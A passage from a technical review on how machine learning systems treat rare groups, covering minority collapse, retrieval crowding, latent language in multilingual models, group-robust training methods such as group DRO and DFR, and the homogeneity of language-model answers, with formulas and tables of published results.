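where λ is defined as before. For the ten classes above, with N = 2,000 at the threshold, this comes to 111 examples, compared with 100 under Hong and Ling's condition. Above the threshold, the rare classes remain distinct, but their vectors are shorter and closer together than those of the common classes. This leaves them a smaller region of the feature space.

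Regularisation matters so much that collapse disappears when it is weak. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, proved that without regularisation the rare-class vectors never coincide at any finite ratio, and that the same is true below a small positive level of regularisation. If half the classes are rare and there is no regularisation, the cosine between two rare-class vectors in the ideal solution is

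(R − 7) / (R − 7 + 2K(2 + √((R + 1)/2)))

With ten classes, the angle between them shrinks from 96° at R = 1 to 70° at R = 100 and 48° at R = 1,000. This agrees with the original experiments. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that collapse in those experiments needed a ratio above 1,000 with weak weight decay, but only about 100 when weight decay was ten times as strong.

A network that avoids collapse can still perform badly on rare classes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet on photographs with R = 100 until it made no errors on the training pictures, which a collapsed network could not have done. On new pictures, it misclassified 98% of those from rare classes and 10% of those from common ones. The error rate for rare classes was lower on other tasks, at 29% for clothing and 6% for handwritten digits. Each rare class had 50 training pictures, compared with 2,525 in the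 balanced version of the test, so these figures combine the effects of imbalance and scarcity.

Recent work extends the theory to contrastive learning, which trains embeddings by pulling related items together and pushing others apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes also collapse in this setting when one class is common enough, and gives an explicit threshold. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) also describes a collapse in contrastive learning, and credits Hong and Ling with the exact threshold for cross-entropy.

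The theory fits small image collections better than large, difficult ones. It predicts that all the features of a class gather at one point, but according to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), this depends on the difficulty of the task. For handwritten digits, variation within classes was about one ten-thousandth of the variation between classes, while for the hardest set of photographs it was larger than the variation between classes. The main theorems also assume that a feature vector has at least about as many entries as there are classes. A language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using vectors with a few thousand entries, so the thresholds don't apply to it directly. The underlying incentive is more general, because a rare token also contributes little to the average loss.

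### Crowding in search results

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system embeds the user's query, finds the documents with the nearest embeddings and passes them to a language model. In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) argue that common subjects can push rare ones out of these results even if every embedding is accurate.

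Suppose someone is looking for a film noir, and the right document lies at some distance from the query. Any document closer than that ranks above it. If other documents lie scattered at random around the query, the number that come closer follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The right document ranks first only if this number is zero:

P(success) ≈ exp(−density × volume)

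Density is the number of documents per unit of space near the query, and volume is the size of the ball centred on the query that reaches the right document. Their product is the expected number of documents closer to the query than the right one. If this number is 0.1, the search succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is 3, the search succeeds 5% of the time.

Real systems often fetch a shortlist of L documents, which a second model reorders. The right document makes the shortlist if fewer than L others are closer. Let I be the share of majority documents that fall inside the ball, and I_min the smallest such share for any minority query. The critical number of majority documents is

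N_c = L / I_min

With a shortlist of 100 and an I_min of 0.001, N_c is 100,000. For a query with exactly this share, the Poisson distribution gives the following chances:

| Majority documents | Expected number closer than the right one | Chance of making the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 80,000 | 80 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 49% |
| 120,000 | 120 | 3% |
| 150,000 | 150 | Almost 0% |

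I_min describes the least exposed minority query, so all the others begin to fail earlier. A query with twice the share reaches its critical point at 50,000 documents. Doubling the shortlist doubles N_c. The chance of success falls more gradually for short lists. If only the top result counts, it falls from 61% at half of N_c to 37% at N_c and 14% at twice N_c.

Ashrafi and Roth tested the idea on unmodified standard embedding models. They kept a small group of items fixed, added more and more similar items from outside it, and checked how often the top result still came from the right group.

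| Rare group | Items added | Top result from the right group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, each with a known duplicate | About 200,000 other questions | Below 60% |
| 50 photographs of otters | About 12,000 photographs of similar mammals | Below 30% |
| 100 posts about Mac hardware | 15,000 posts on other topics | About 20% |
| 50 film noir plots | About 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots | Below 20% |

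Success was near 100% while there were few outside items, and returning more results improved it only modestly. Some decline was unavoidable because there were almost no wrong items to retrieve at the start. By the end, a random pick from the film plots would have been a film noir only about 2% of the time, so the embeddings still carried useful information about style. Success on the duplicate questions fell over an eightfold increase in competing questions, from 25,000 to 200,000, which looks more like a steady decline than a sudden collapse.

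A longer shortlist did not solve the problem on the newsgroup posts. It would have helped a perfect second-stage model, but the actual model stopped improving or got worse with more than 100 candidates, apparently because so many wrong posts resembled the right ones. Searching only within a labelled category, such as a genre, would avoid the competition altogether. Ashrafi and Roth recommend this but did not test it, and it works only if the rare category has a label.

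The static theory assumes a shortlist of fixed length, one right document per query and randomly scattered competitors. If a query has several right documents, the critical number rises, but success still falls exponentially beyond it. Ashrafi and Roth also argue that real documents cluster, which would make crowding worse than the formula predicts. In their simulation, clustering lowered the critical number from about 200,000 to 5,000. But the average document in the clustered version was also 72 times as likely to fall inside the ball. Having more close competitors would be enough to explain the drop, so the simulation doesn't show how much clustering itself adds.

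### Can user feedback make crowding worse?

Some systems also adjust document embeddings in response to what users search for. Ashrafi and Roth model this as a balance between two forces. Updates for accuracy pull documents towards frequent queries, and random noise spreads them out. When noise is negligible, the density of documents at a point x settles at

ρ_D(x) = max(0, (1/C) ln(ρ_G(x)/τ))

Here ρ_G is the density of queries, C is a constant and τ is a cutoff that depends on the system. If C is 1, a subject whose query density is 100 times the cutoff has a document density of 4.6, and one at ten times the cutoff has 2.3. A subject at or below the cutoff has a document density of zero. Its documents still exist, but their embeddings have moved towards more popular subjects, so the original queries no longer find them.

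In a simulation with 50 film noir plots and 500 crime plots, the system found film noir almost perfectly at first. After 1,500 rounds of updates, it still succeeded more than 80% of the time, even though the two groups had moved steadily closer together. Its success rate then fell below 10% within another 500 rounds. The shrinking distance between the groups was visible throughout, but a developer who monitored only the success rate would have had little warning.

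The conditions favoured this outcome because film noir made up 9% of the plots but only 2% of the simulated queries, and because each query pulled in every sufficiently similar document, whether or not it was relevant. Rare subjects also disappear completely only if noise is assumed to be negligible. With any noise, the model's equation leaves every subject a positive density, although it may be too small to be useful. Systems that compute their embeddings once and never update them face only the static kind of crowding.

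### Do language models work in English?

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers often read these states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which words the model would predict at that point. If a model is translating the French *thé* into the Turkish *çay*, for example, the lens might show the English *tea* halfway through.

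Several studies have found this detour through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reviews evidence that middle layers predict English words before words in the target language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also found that models represent concepts in a largely English-centred space, though this varied between models and did not always hold for words with little meaning of their own.

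Languages differ in how closely they approach this shared space. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) traced 1,000 sentences in each of five languages through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The languages started in separate regions, moved towards a common, English-like region in the middle layers and separated again near the output. Japanese and Korean, which are linguistically distant from English, never fully joined the others.

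What researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three probes on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the ordinary logit lens. Another, the tuned lens, first corrects for differences between the middle layers and the last. The third measured which language's typical hidden states were nearest, without using words. On non-English questions about regional knowledge, the logit lens indicated much more English than the other two probes.

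These results need not contradict each other. A hidden state can lie among the typical states for French and still produce an English word when a researcher passes it directly through the output step. Since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which probe, if any, was right. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

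When translating between languages other than English, Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, often kept English words as likely candidates in its middle layers. This tendency was weaker in Aya-23, a multilingual model, and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, caused little systematic shift towards English, so the tendency seems to come mainly from earlier training. A broader mix of training languages appears to reduce it.

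Using less English internally does not necessarily make a model better for speakers of other languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compared the probabilities that models internally assigned to answers in a user's language and to their English equivalents. Larger models worked more in separate regions for each language than smaller models did, and less in a space shared across languages. The English answers were usually more accurate, and accuracy fell as models moved away from the shared space. A Turkish speaker may therefore benefit when a model draws on facts it learned in English, as long as those facts also apply in Turkey.

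Other languages can also influence how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with matched models that also learned a second language, and examined where English concepts such as *wedding dress* lay relative to fixed contrasts in meaning. In 32 comparisons, the positions of English concepts differed more between the bilingual and English-only models than among the English-only models. The same English concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. The experiments don't establish what share of the training data a language needs to have this effect.

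### Is minority knowledge missing or unused?

A model that processes text internally in English-like terms does not necessarily default to Western customs. It could process a question about Korean weddings this way and still describe the ceremony correctly, or it could answer in fluent Korean but describe an American wedding. The studies of internal language don't measure which customs a model assumes, so they are only indirect evidence about culture.

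A researcher can test whether a model lacks cultural knowledge by asking it the same question with and without naming the place. Suppose a model is asked in Korean what guests usually give at a wedding. It suggests a toaster, but correctly answers "cash in an envelope" when the question mentions Korea. The model has the knowledge but does not use it by default. If naming Korea doesn't help, the model may lack the knowledge, or that wording may have failed to bring it out.

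The distinction matters because more training data can supply missing knowledge, while a better prompt may be enough to bring out knowledge that the model already has. The comparison of internal answers in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* suggests that models do sometimes fail to express knowledge they have, at least for facts. If the English version of an answer is right inside the model but the final answer in another language is wrong, the model has lost the information on the way to the output. Customs may be different, because the model has to choose between several answers that are each correct somewhere.

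### Can interpretability tools miss rare concepts?

Failure to find a concept inside a model is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because some probes can detect only the concepts a researcher chose in advance. For example, the nearest-language probe in the study by Bayazit and colleagues divides its probability among a fixed set of 27 languages, so its output for a hidden state from any other language is a mixture of those 27. The set left out languages with very little data, which are the ones a model is most likely to represent badly.

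The logit lens has a different limitation, because it shows only single tokens. Vocabularies usually include common English words as whole tokens but split many words from rarer languages into fragments. A fragment can begin several words, possibly in several languages, so a rare concept is harder to recognise even if the hidden state represents it well.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts without listing them in advance, have a problem similar to that of k-means. They learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each hidden state from only a few of them. In the basic version, training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty for using many directions. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more entry. A direction for a regional dish lowers the squared error by 50 whenever the dish comes up, which is once in a million tokens. Another direction, which separates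 two shades of a common concept, lowers it by only 0.1 but does so once in a thousand tokens. The average improvement is 0.00005 for the dish and 0.0001 for the common concept, so the common concept gets the entry.

A larger dictionary makes room for rarer concepts, but the training text must also contain them often enough for the tool to learn them. Researchers interested in a particular minority can instead collect examples of its concepts and train a probe on those, but they must know in advance what to look for. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it when it answers.

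## Can training protect rare groups, even unlabelled ones?

Suppose 95% of a model's data comes from one group and 5% from another, and the model gets 2% of the common group's examples wrong and 40% of the rare group's. Its overall error rate is only 3.9% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%), so the average hides the gap even more than in the earlier example of brewing advice. If developers know which examples belong to the rare group, several training methods can narrow the gap. Developers can also search for groups that nobody has labelled, but this is less reliable.

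### Looking past the average

Disaggregated evaluation reports a model's results separately for each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, which is 60% in the example. Average group accuracy weights every group equally regardless of size, so it is 79% here, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 96.1%.

A rare group can be a whole class, such as a species of bird, or an unusual part of a common class. To study the second kind, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. Most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly but only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst,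 because it relied on the background to identify the bird.

They found similar gaps in two existing datasets. In CelebA, the model judges whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures, and accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually accompany contradictions in this dataset, and accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

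### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest correction makes errors on rare groups count for more. If ℓ is the loss on an example and g its group, reweighting minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ w(gᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), where w(g) = 1/(share of group g)

If the groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, the weights are about 1.05 and 20, so both groups contribute equally to the total. Resampling achieves the same balance by drawing training examples from each group equally often. But the model then either sees the same few rare examples repeatedly, and may memorise them, or never sees many of the common ones.

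Sagawa and colleagues tested resampling with carefully tuned settings. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about two percentage points on each. But on MultiNLI, resampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8% and average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2%, apparently because it gave the smallest group too much weight relative to the others.

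### Logit adjustment for rare classes

When the rare groups are classes, developers can correct the model's scores instead. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, aim for a low balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. Always guessing that people drink coffee has a balanced error of 50%, however rare tea drinkers are. If f_y(x) is the score (or logit) for class y and π_y is that class's share of the training data, their method picks the class with the highest value of

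f_y(x) − τ log π_y

With τ = 1, this amounts to dividing each class's probability by its share of the training data. Suppose gulls make up 95% of the training pictures and terns 5%, and a classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of showing a gull and 20% of showing a tern. Dividing by the shares gives 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for the gull and 0.20/0.05 = 4 for the tern, so the adjusted classifier picks the tern. Other values of τ compensate for networks whose probabilities are overconfident or underconfident.

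Developers can also build the adjustment into training, with the loss

ℓ = log[1 + Σ(y′≠y) (π_y′/π_y)^τ exp(f_y′(x) − f_y(x))]

For a picture of a tern, the gull's term is now 19 times as large, so the tern's score must exceed the gull's by an extra 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) to reach the same loss. On small photographs in ten categories, where the most common category was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, adjusting the scores after training reduced the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, or to 19.1% with the best value of τ. On iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, the error fell from 38.7% to 34.0% with adjustment after training and to 33.6% with the adjusted loss.

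Adjusting the scores after training can't separate rare classes whose vectors have merged through minority collapse, because equally rare classes get the same bonus and their scores stay tied. Changing the training loss may help. *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attributes collapse to the common classes, whose many examples push the vectors of all the rare classes in nearly the same direction. The loss it derives to balance these forces has the same form as the loss above with τ = 1.

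Logit adjustment also assumes that a class looks the same in training and in use, but *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of examples may not show a rare class's full range. Combining two corrections can also overcorrect. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a method that augments the images reached 26.1% accuracy on the rarest classes with logit adjustment and 18.2% with balanced resampling. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from over 62% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy was lower than with either correction alone.

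### Optimising for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Socially fair k-means applies the same principle to clustering, and some methods for language models apply it to the reward of the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, multiply it at each step by exp(η × the group's loss), rescale the weights to sum to 1, and use them to update the model. If η is 0.1 and two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the worse-off group's weight reaches 86% after 20 steps. In practice, that group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle.

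Group DRO therefore adjusts to how badly the model does on each group, whereas ordinary reweighting depends only on group size. In the same tuned comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, where resampling had failed. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training. For complicated models, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the same result. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

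### Why large networks can defeat these corrections

A large network can memorise its training data, including the rare examples. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, so giving the rare group more weight barely changes the total loss. Reweighting and group DRO therefore have little left to correct, even though the network may still misclassify new examples from the rare group.

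Sagawa and colleagues showed this by varying how strongly they regularised the network. They trained it until it fitted the training data, increased weight decay by a factor of 1,000 or more, or stopped training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
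| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Stronger regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst group, because a network that can't fit every example fails on the rare ones first. Combined with group DRO, it forced the network to learn features that work for every group.

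Models still tend to do worse on small groups in new data than in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

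Retraining only the last layer is an alternative that takes less compute. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained network's features fixed and refits the final layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. It assumes that the network has learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. The balanced set should consist of examples the network wasn't trained on, since it may have memorised the ones it was.

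DFR becomes harder to apply when a model uses several shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each additional shortcut splits the data into smaller groups. Two classes and three shortcuts, each present or absent, already produce 16 groups to balance. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that even high worst-group accuracy does not show that a network's features have become independent of a shortcut.

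### Finding groups through errors and embeddings

All these methods require a group label for each example, but a developer may not know that a group exists. The model's errors can provide clues. In the opening example, the rare group makes up 5% of the data but 51% of the errors. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

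Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this can work. Let ρ be the share of examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer, and ε the probability that the model departs from the shortcut. The rare group's share of the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

If the shortcut works 95% of the time and the model departs from it 2% of the time, 72% of the errors come from the rare group. If the model departs from it 20% of the time, the share drops to 17%, and most of the extra weight goes to ordinary mistakes. Mislabelled examples also look like errors, so the method can give them extra weight as if they were a rare group.

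Garg and colleagues use errors to build a tree of classifiers. After a first round of training, they assign correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch of their class and the rest to a "hard" one, then train the network to predict the branch as well as the class. The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of one group in a set of skin images. A branch can capture most of a group and still consist mainly of other examples. If it contains 80% of a group that makes up 1% of the data, and 5% of all other examples, only 14% of its members belong to the group. The method also fails if the rare examples are easy to learn, because the model then makes few errors on them.

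Embeddings can also reveal unlabelled groups. A network that relies on backgrounds records them in its embeddings, so waterbirds on land may form a separate cluster within the waterbird class. GEORGE, a method that clusters embeddings and treats the clusters as groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. It came much closer to group DRO on coloured digits, where the shortcut was simply the colour. Worst-group accuracy there was 0% with ordinary training, 76.4% with GEORGE and 78.5% with group DRO using true group labels.

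Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried a related method that clusters heat maps of the parts of each picture that influenced the model's decision. Most of their image sets had only ten examples in each rare group. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Outlining clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map worked better, but the results were still unusable in four of nine settings. The method grouped a set of tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and a set of portraits by background colour instead of gender. A developer who didn't already know what to look for could easily have mistaken these for the important groups.

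### Minority views among annotators

The people who label training data can also form hidden groups. Developers usually combine their answers by majority vote, which erases the minority's judgement before training starts. Recording the share of annotators who chose each answer preserves disagreement, but doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time. Sorting annotators by demographics assumes that people of the same age or party think alike.

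Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, instead grouped annotations by behaviour. They trained models to predict how each annotator would label each text, using the text and an anonymous identifier but no demographic information. They took the model's final hidden state for each annotator-text pair as an embedding. They then reduced the embeddings' dimensions, clustered them with methods such as k-means, and only then compared the clusters with the annotators' politics and education.

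In one dataset, 784 annotators judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. The best model produced 19 clusters, of which seven differed clearly from the whole dataset in political make-up and four in education. In the other dataset, 398 annotators responded to statements about global warming. Republicans made up 21% of the annotators but 60% of one cluster. Another cluster over-represented Republicans with higher degrees, a minority within a minority. Its members gave fewer neutral answers than others and agreed more readily with technical statements about the climate.

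The method failed on the smallest political group in the global warming data, the 4% of annotators listed as "Other". Vitsakis and colleagues report that this group was too small for their clustering to separate. Another reason may be that its members had little in common, since the label covered everyone who was not a Democrat, Republican or independent.

The evidence that the other clusters represent shared views is also limited. Vitsakis and colleagues chose their examples from a single clustering run and interpreted them by hand. Some alternative versions of the method mainly grouped annotations by the annotator's identifier or by similar sentences. The researchers did not train a model to serve the clusters better. They warn that developers could use the method to remove minority views from a dataset.

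### Which methods hold up?

Garg and colleagues compared their tree with earlier methods on several image collections. Most figures for the earlier methods come from previous papers, so the training conditions were not identical. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% / 97.3% | 40.3% / 95.7% |
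| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% / 92.7% | 89.3% / 92.8% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% / 96.7% | 86.9% / 91.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| GEORGE (clusters embeddings) | None | 76.2% / 95.7% | 53.7% / 94.6% |
| ExMap (clusters heat maps) | None | 92.5% / 96.0% | 84.4% / 91.8% |
| Tree of classifiers | None | 88.0% / 92.8% | 86.1% / 88.4% |

Group DRO and DFR still perform well when group labels are available, and the best methods without labels perform nearly as well. All of them lower average accuracy, by 0.6 to 7.7 points. JTT finds its groups without labels, but developers still need labelled validation data to choose its settings. The tree avoids this by using its branches in place of the groups, which works only if the branches resemble the groups.

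These benchmarks have a fairly large number of rare-group examples, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. In eight of Delzer and Bender's nine settings, the training set had 800 pictures, with eight in each rare group. Averaged over all nine, worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction. Even with true group labels, it rose to only 36% with DFR and 48% with group DRO. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had no new examples for retraining. In most settings, the network already classified all 32 pictures in the balanced set correctly, so there was almost nothing to correct. On images of ovarian follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

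The highest average, 63%, came from counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that Bender helped develop. It alters pictures until the model's prediction changes, then has a teacher check whether the class has really changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the picture to the training data with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data. A developer facing this problem would not have such data and would need a human expert as the teacher instead.

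Small validation sets make it hard to choose between models. Delzer and Bender had two validation pictures for each rare group in most settings, and a model that classifies half of a rare group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both pictures right. In one setting, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with partly wrong ones. This difference is probably due to chance in model selection.

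If a group is missing from the training data, there are no examples of it to reweight or cluster. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compared methods on the usual Waterbirds data and on a version in which every training picture had the expected background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% with ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% with Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased model performs poorly.

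## How alike are the answers of language models?

Researchers can score a bird classifier group by group because every picture has a correct label. A request such as "Write a metaphor involving time" has no correct answer, so they compare a model's answers with each other, with other models' answers and with people's answers. In most such comparisons, one model's answers to the same request are more alike than different people's answers. Similarity between different models is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the measure and the baseline.

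### Five measures of variety

The most common measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Suppose two metaphors with the same image have a similarity of 0.9 and two with different images have 0.7. Ten river metaphors then average 0.90, nine river metaphors and one thief metaphor average 0.86, and ten metaphors with different images average 0.70. Complete repetition and complete variety therefore differ by only 0.2. An average of 0.86 could also come from ten river metaphors with more varied wording.

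Word-level measures compare answers without using embeddings. One divides the number of different word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of sequences. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six word pairs, of which four are different, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The years flow like water" score 1, although they share an idea. The score also falls as the number of answers grows, because common phrases recur. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the overlap for each pair of answers and averages the results.

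Logical measures count contradictions between answers as a sign of variety. This suits factual claims and opinions better than suggestions, since "Try a coffee" and "Try a tea" are different but compatible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) applied several measures to the same answers and got different results. After further training, the answers were closer in meaning, as measured by their embeddings, but their vocabulary had not narrowed in the same way and they still made logically distinct claims.

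The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number. Divide the table of similarities by the number of answers, find its eigenvalues λᵢ (which show how the variety is spread over independent directions and sum to 1), and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two identical answers score 1 and two unrelated ones score 2. Coffee and tea, which had a similarity of 0.96 in the earlier example, score 1.10. But errors in the embeddings also affect the score. If different images have a similarity of 0.7, ten metaphors with ten different images score only 3.2.

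A researcher can also sort the answers by idea and calculate the effective number from the share of each idea. The result depends on how fine the categories are, for example whether an ocean counts as a kind of river. Readers also need to know the share of the most common idea, because an effective number near 2 can mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea and many rare ones.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 25 measures of similarity with human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form, and the latter was not significant. For meaning, matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised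 the correlation to 0.61, and overlap in wording gave about 0.53. For form, the measure with the highest correlation was whether both answers used lists (0.59).

Embeddings did better in the earlier test by Jain and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.78. One possible reason is that Qiu and colleagues edited some of their pairs to vary the form while keeping the meaning. Each test used only about 100 pairs.

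### What "Artificial Hivemind" found

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study of this question. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for ideas. The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens, so the answers could vary.

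In 79% of cases, the mean similarity among a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Even with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

Another test pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models to the same request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 could have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers. The study's plot of the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" appeared to show two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

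The researchers also tested whether automatic raters can recognise that several different answers are equally good. For 50 of the requests, they collected 18,750 human ratings of single answers and 12,500 human comparisons of two answers. Each item was judged by 25 people, who often disagreed. The researchers compared the average human judgement with the scores of six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three kinds of score matched human judgement less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed with each other.

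This matters because a reward model that scores two equally popular answers differently will train a language model to prefer one of them. However, some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect. When people rate a group of answers almost equally, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so even an unbiased judge would have a lower correlation with the human averages. The drop alone does not show that reward models are biased against unusual answers.

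### Two clusters or one dominant image?

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the time example in two sets of answers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, and the original researchers gave them 2,150 answers from 43 models (a different set from the 25 in the plot). A language model, Claude Fable 5, recorded what each answer compared time to, which could be more than one thing.

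| | New answers | Original researchers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Answers with the next most common image | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Answers with a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of images | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| River's share of answers with a single image | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The answers therefore have one dominant image and many rare ones. A two-dimensional plot can easily hide this pattern, because two dimensions kept only about 18% of the variation in the original researchers' answers.

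The effective numbers in the table make the answers look more varied than they are. In the new set, 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. In the older set, one model wrote long brainstorming lists, and leaving that model out lowers the effective number from 7.1 to 2.05.

Time was also an extreme example. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it had the least variety within models. When they sorted samples of answers by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature.

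In their figures, differences between models also account for about 44% of the variety in answers over all 12 topics. They measured variety with Rao's quadratic entropy, the average cosine distance between answers, which is the sum of the average variety within each model and the variety between the models' average embeddings. For the topic of time, the total was 0.301, of which 0.144 was within models and 0.157, or about half, was between them. The between-model part would have been close to zero if every model had drawn on the same range of answers. Some of the difference between models may be in style or formatting rather than ideas.

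### How similar are answers with different ideas?

*Artificial Hivemind* judged its similarity threshold of 0.8 against pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues, who measured a median similarity of 0.11 for such pairs, consider this baseline too low.

They therefore built a stricter null baseline from answers to the same request that express different ideas. They identified the ideas by clustering embeddings for 50 requests and by having a language model label the answers to 15 requests. The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels.

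| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, min-p sampling (*Artificial Hivemind*) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, identified by clustering | 61% | 32% |
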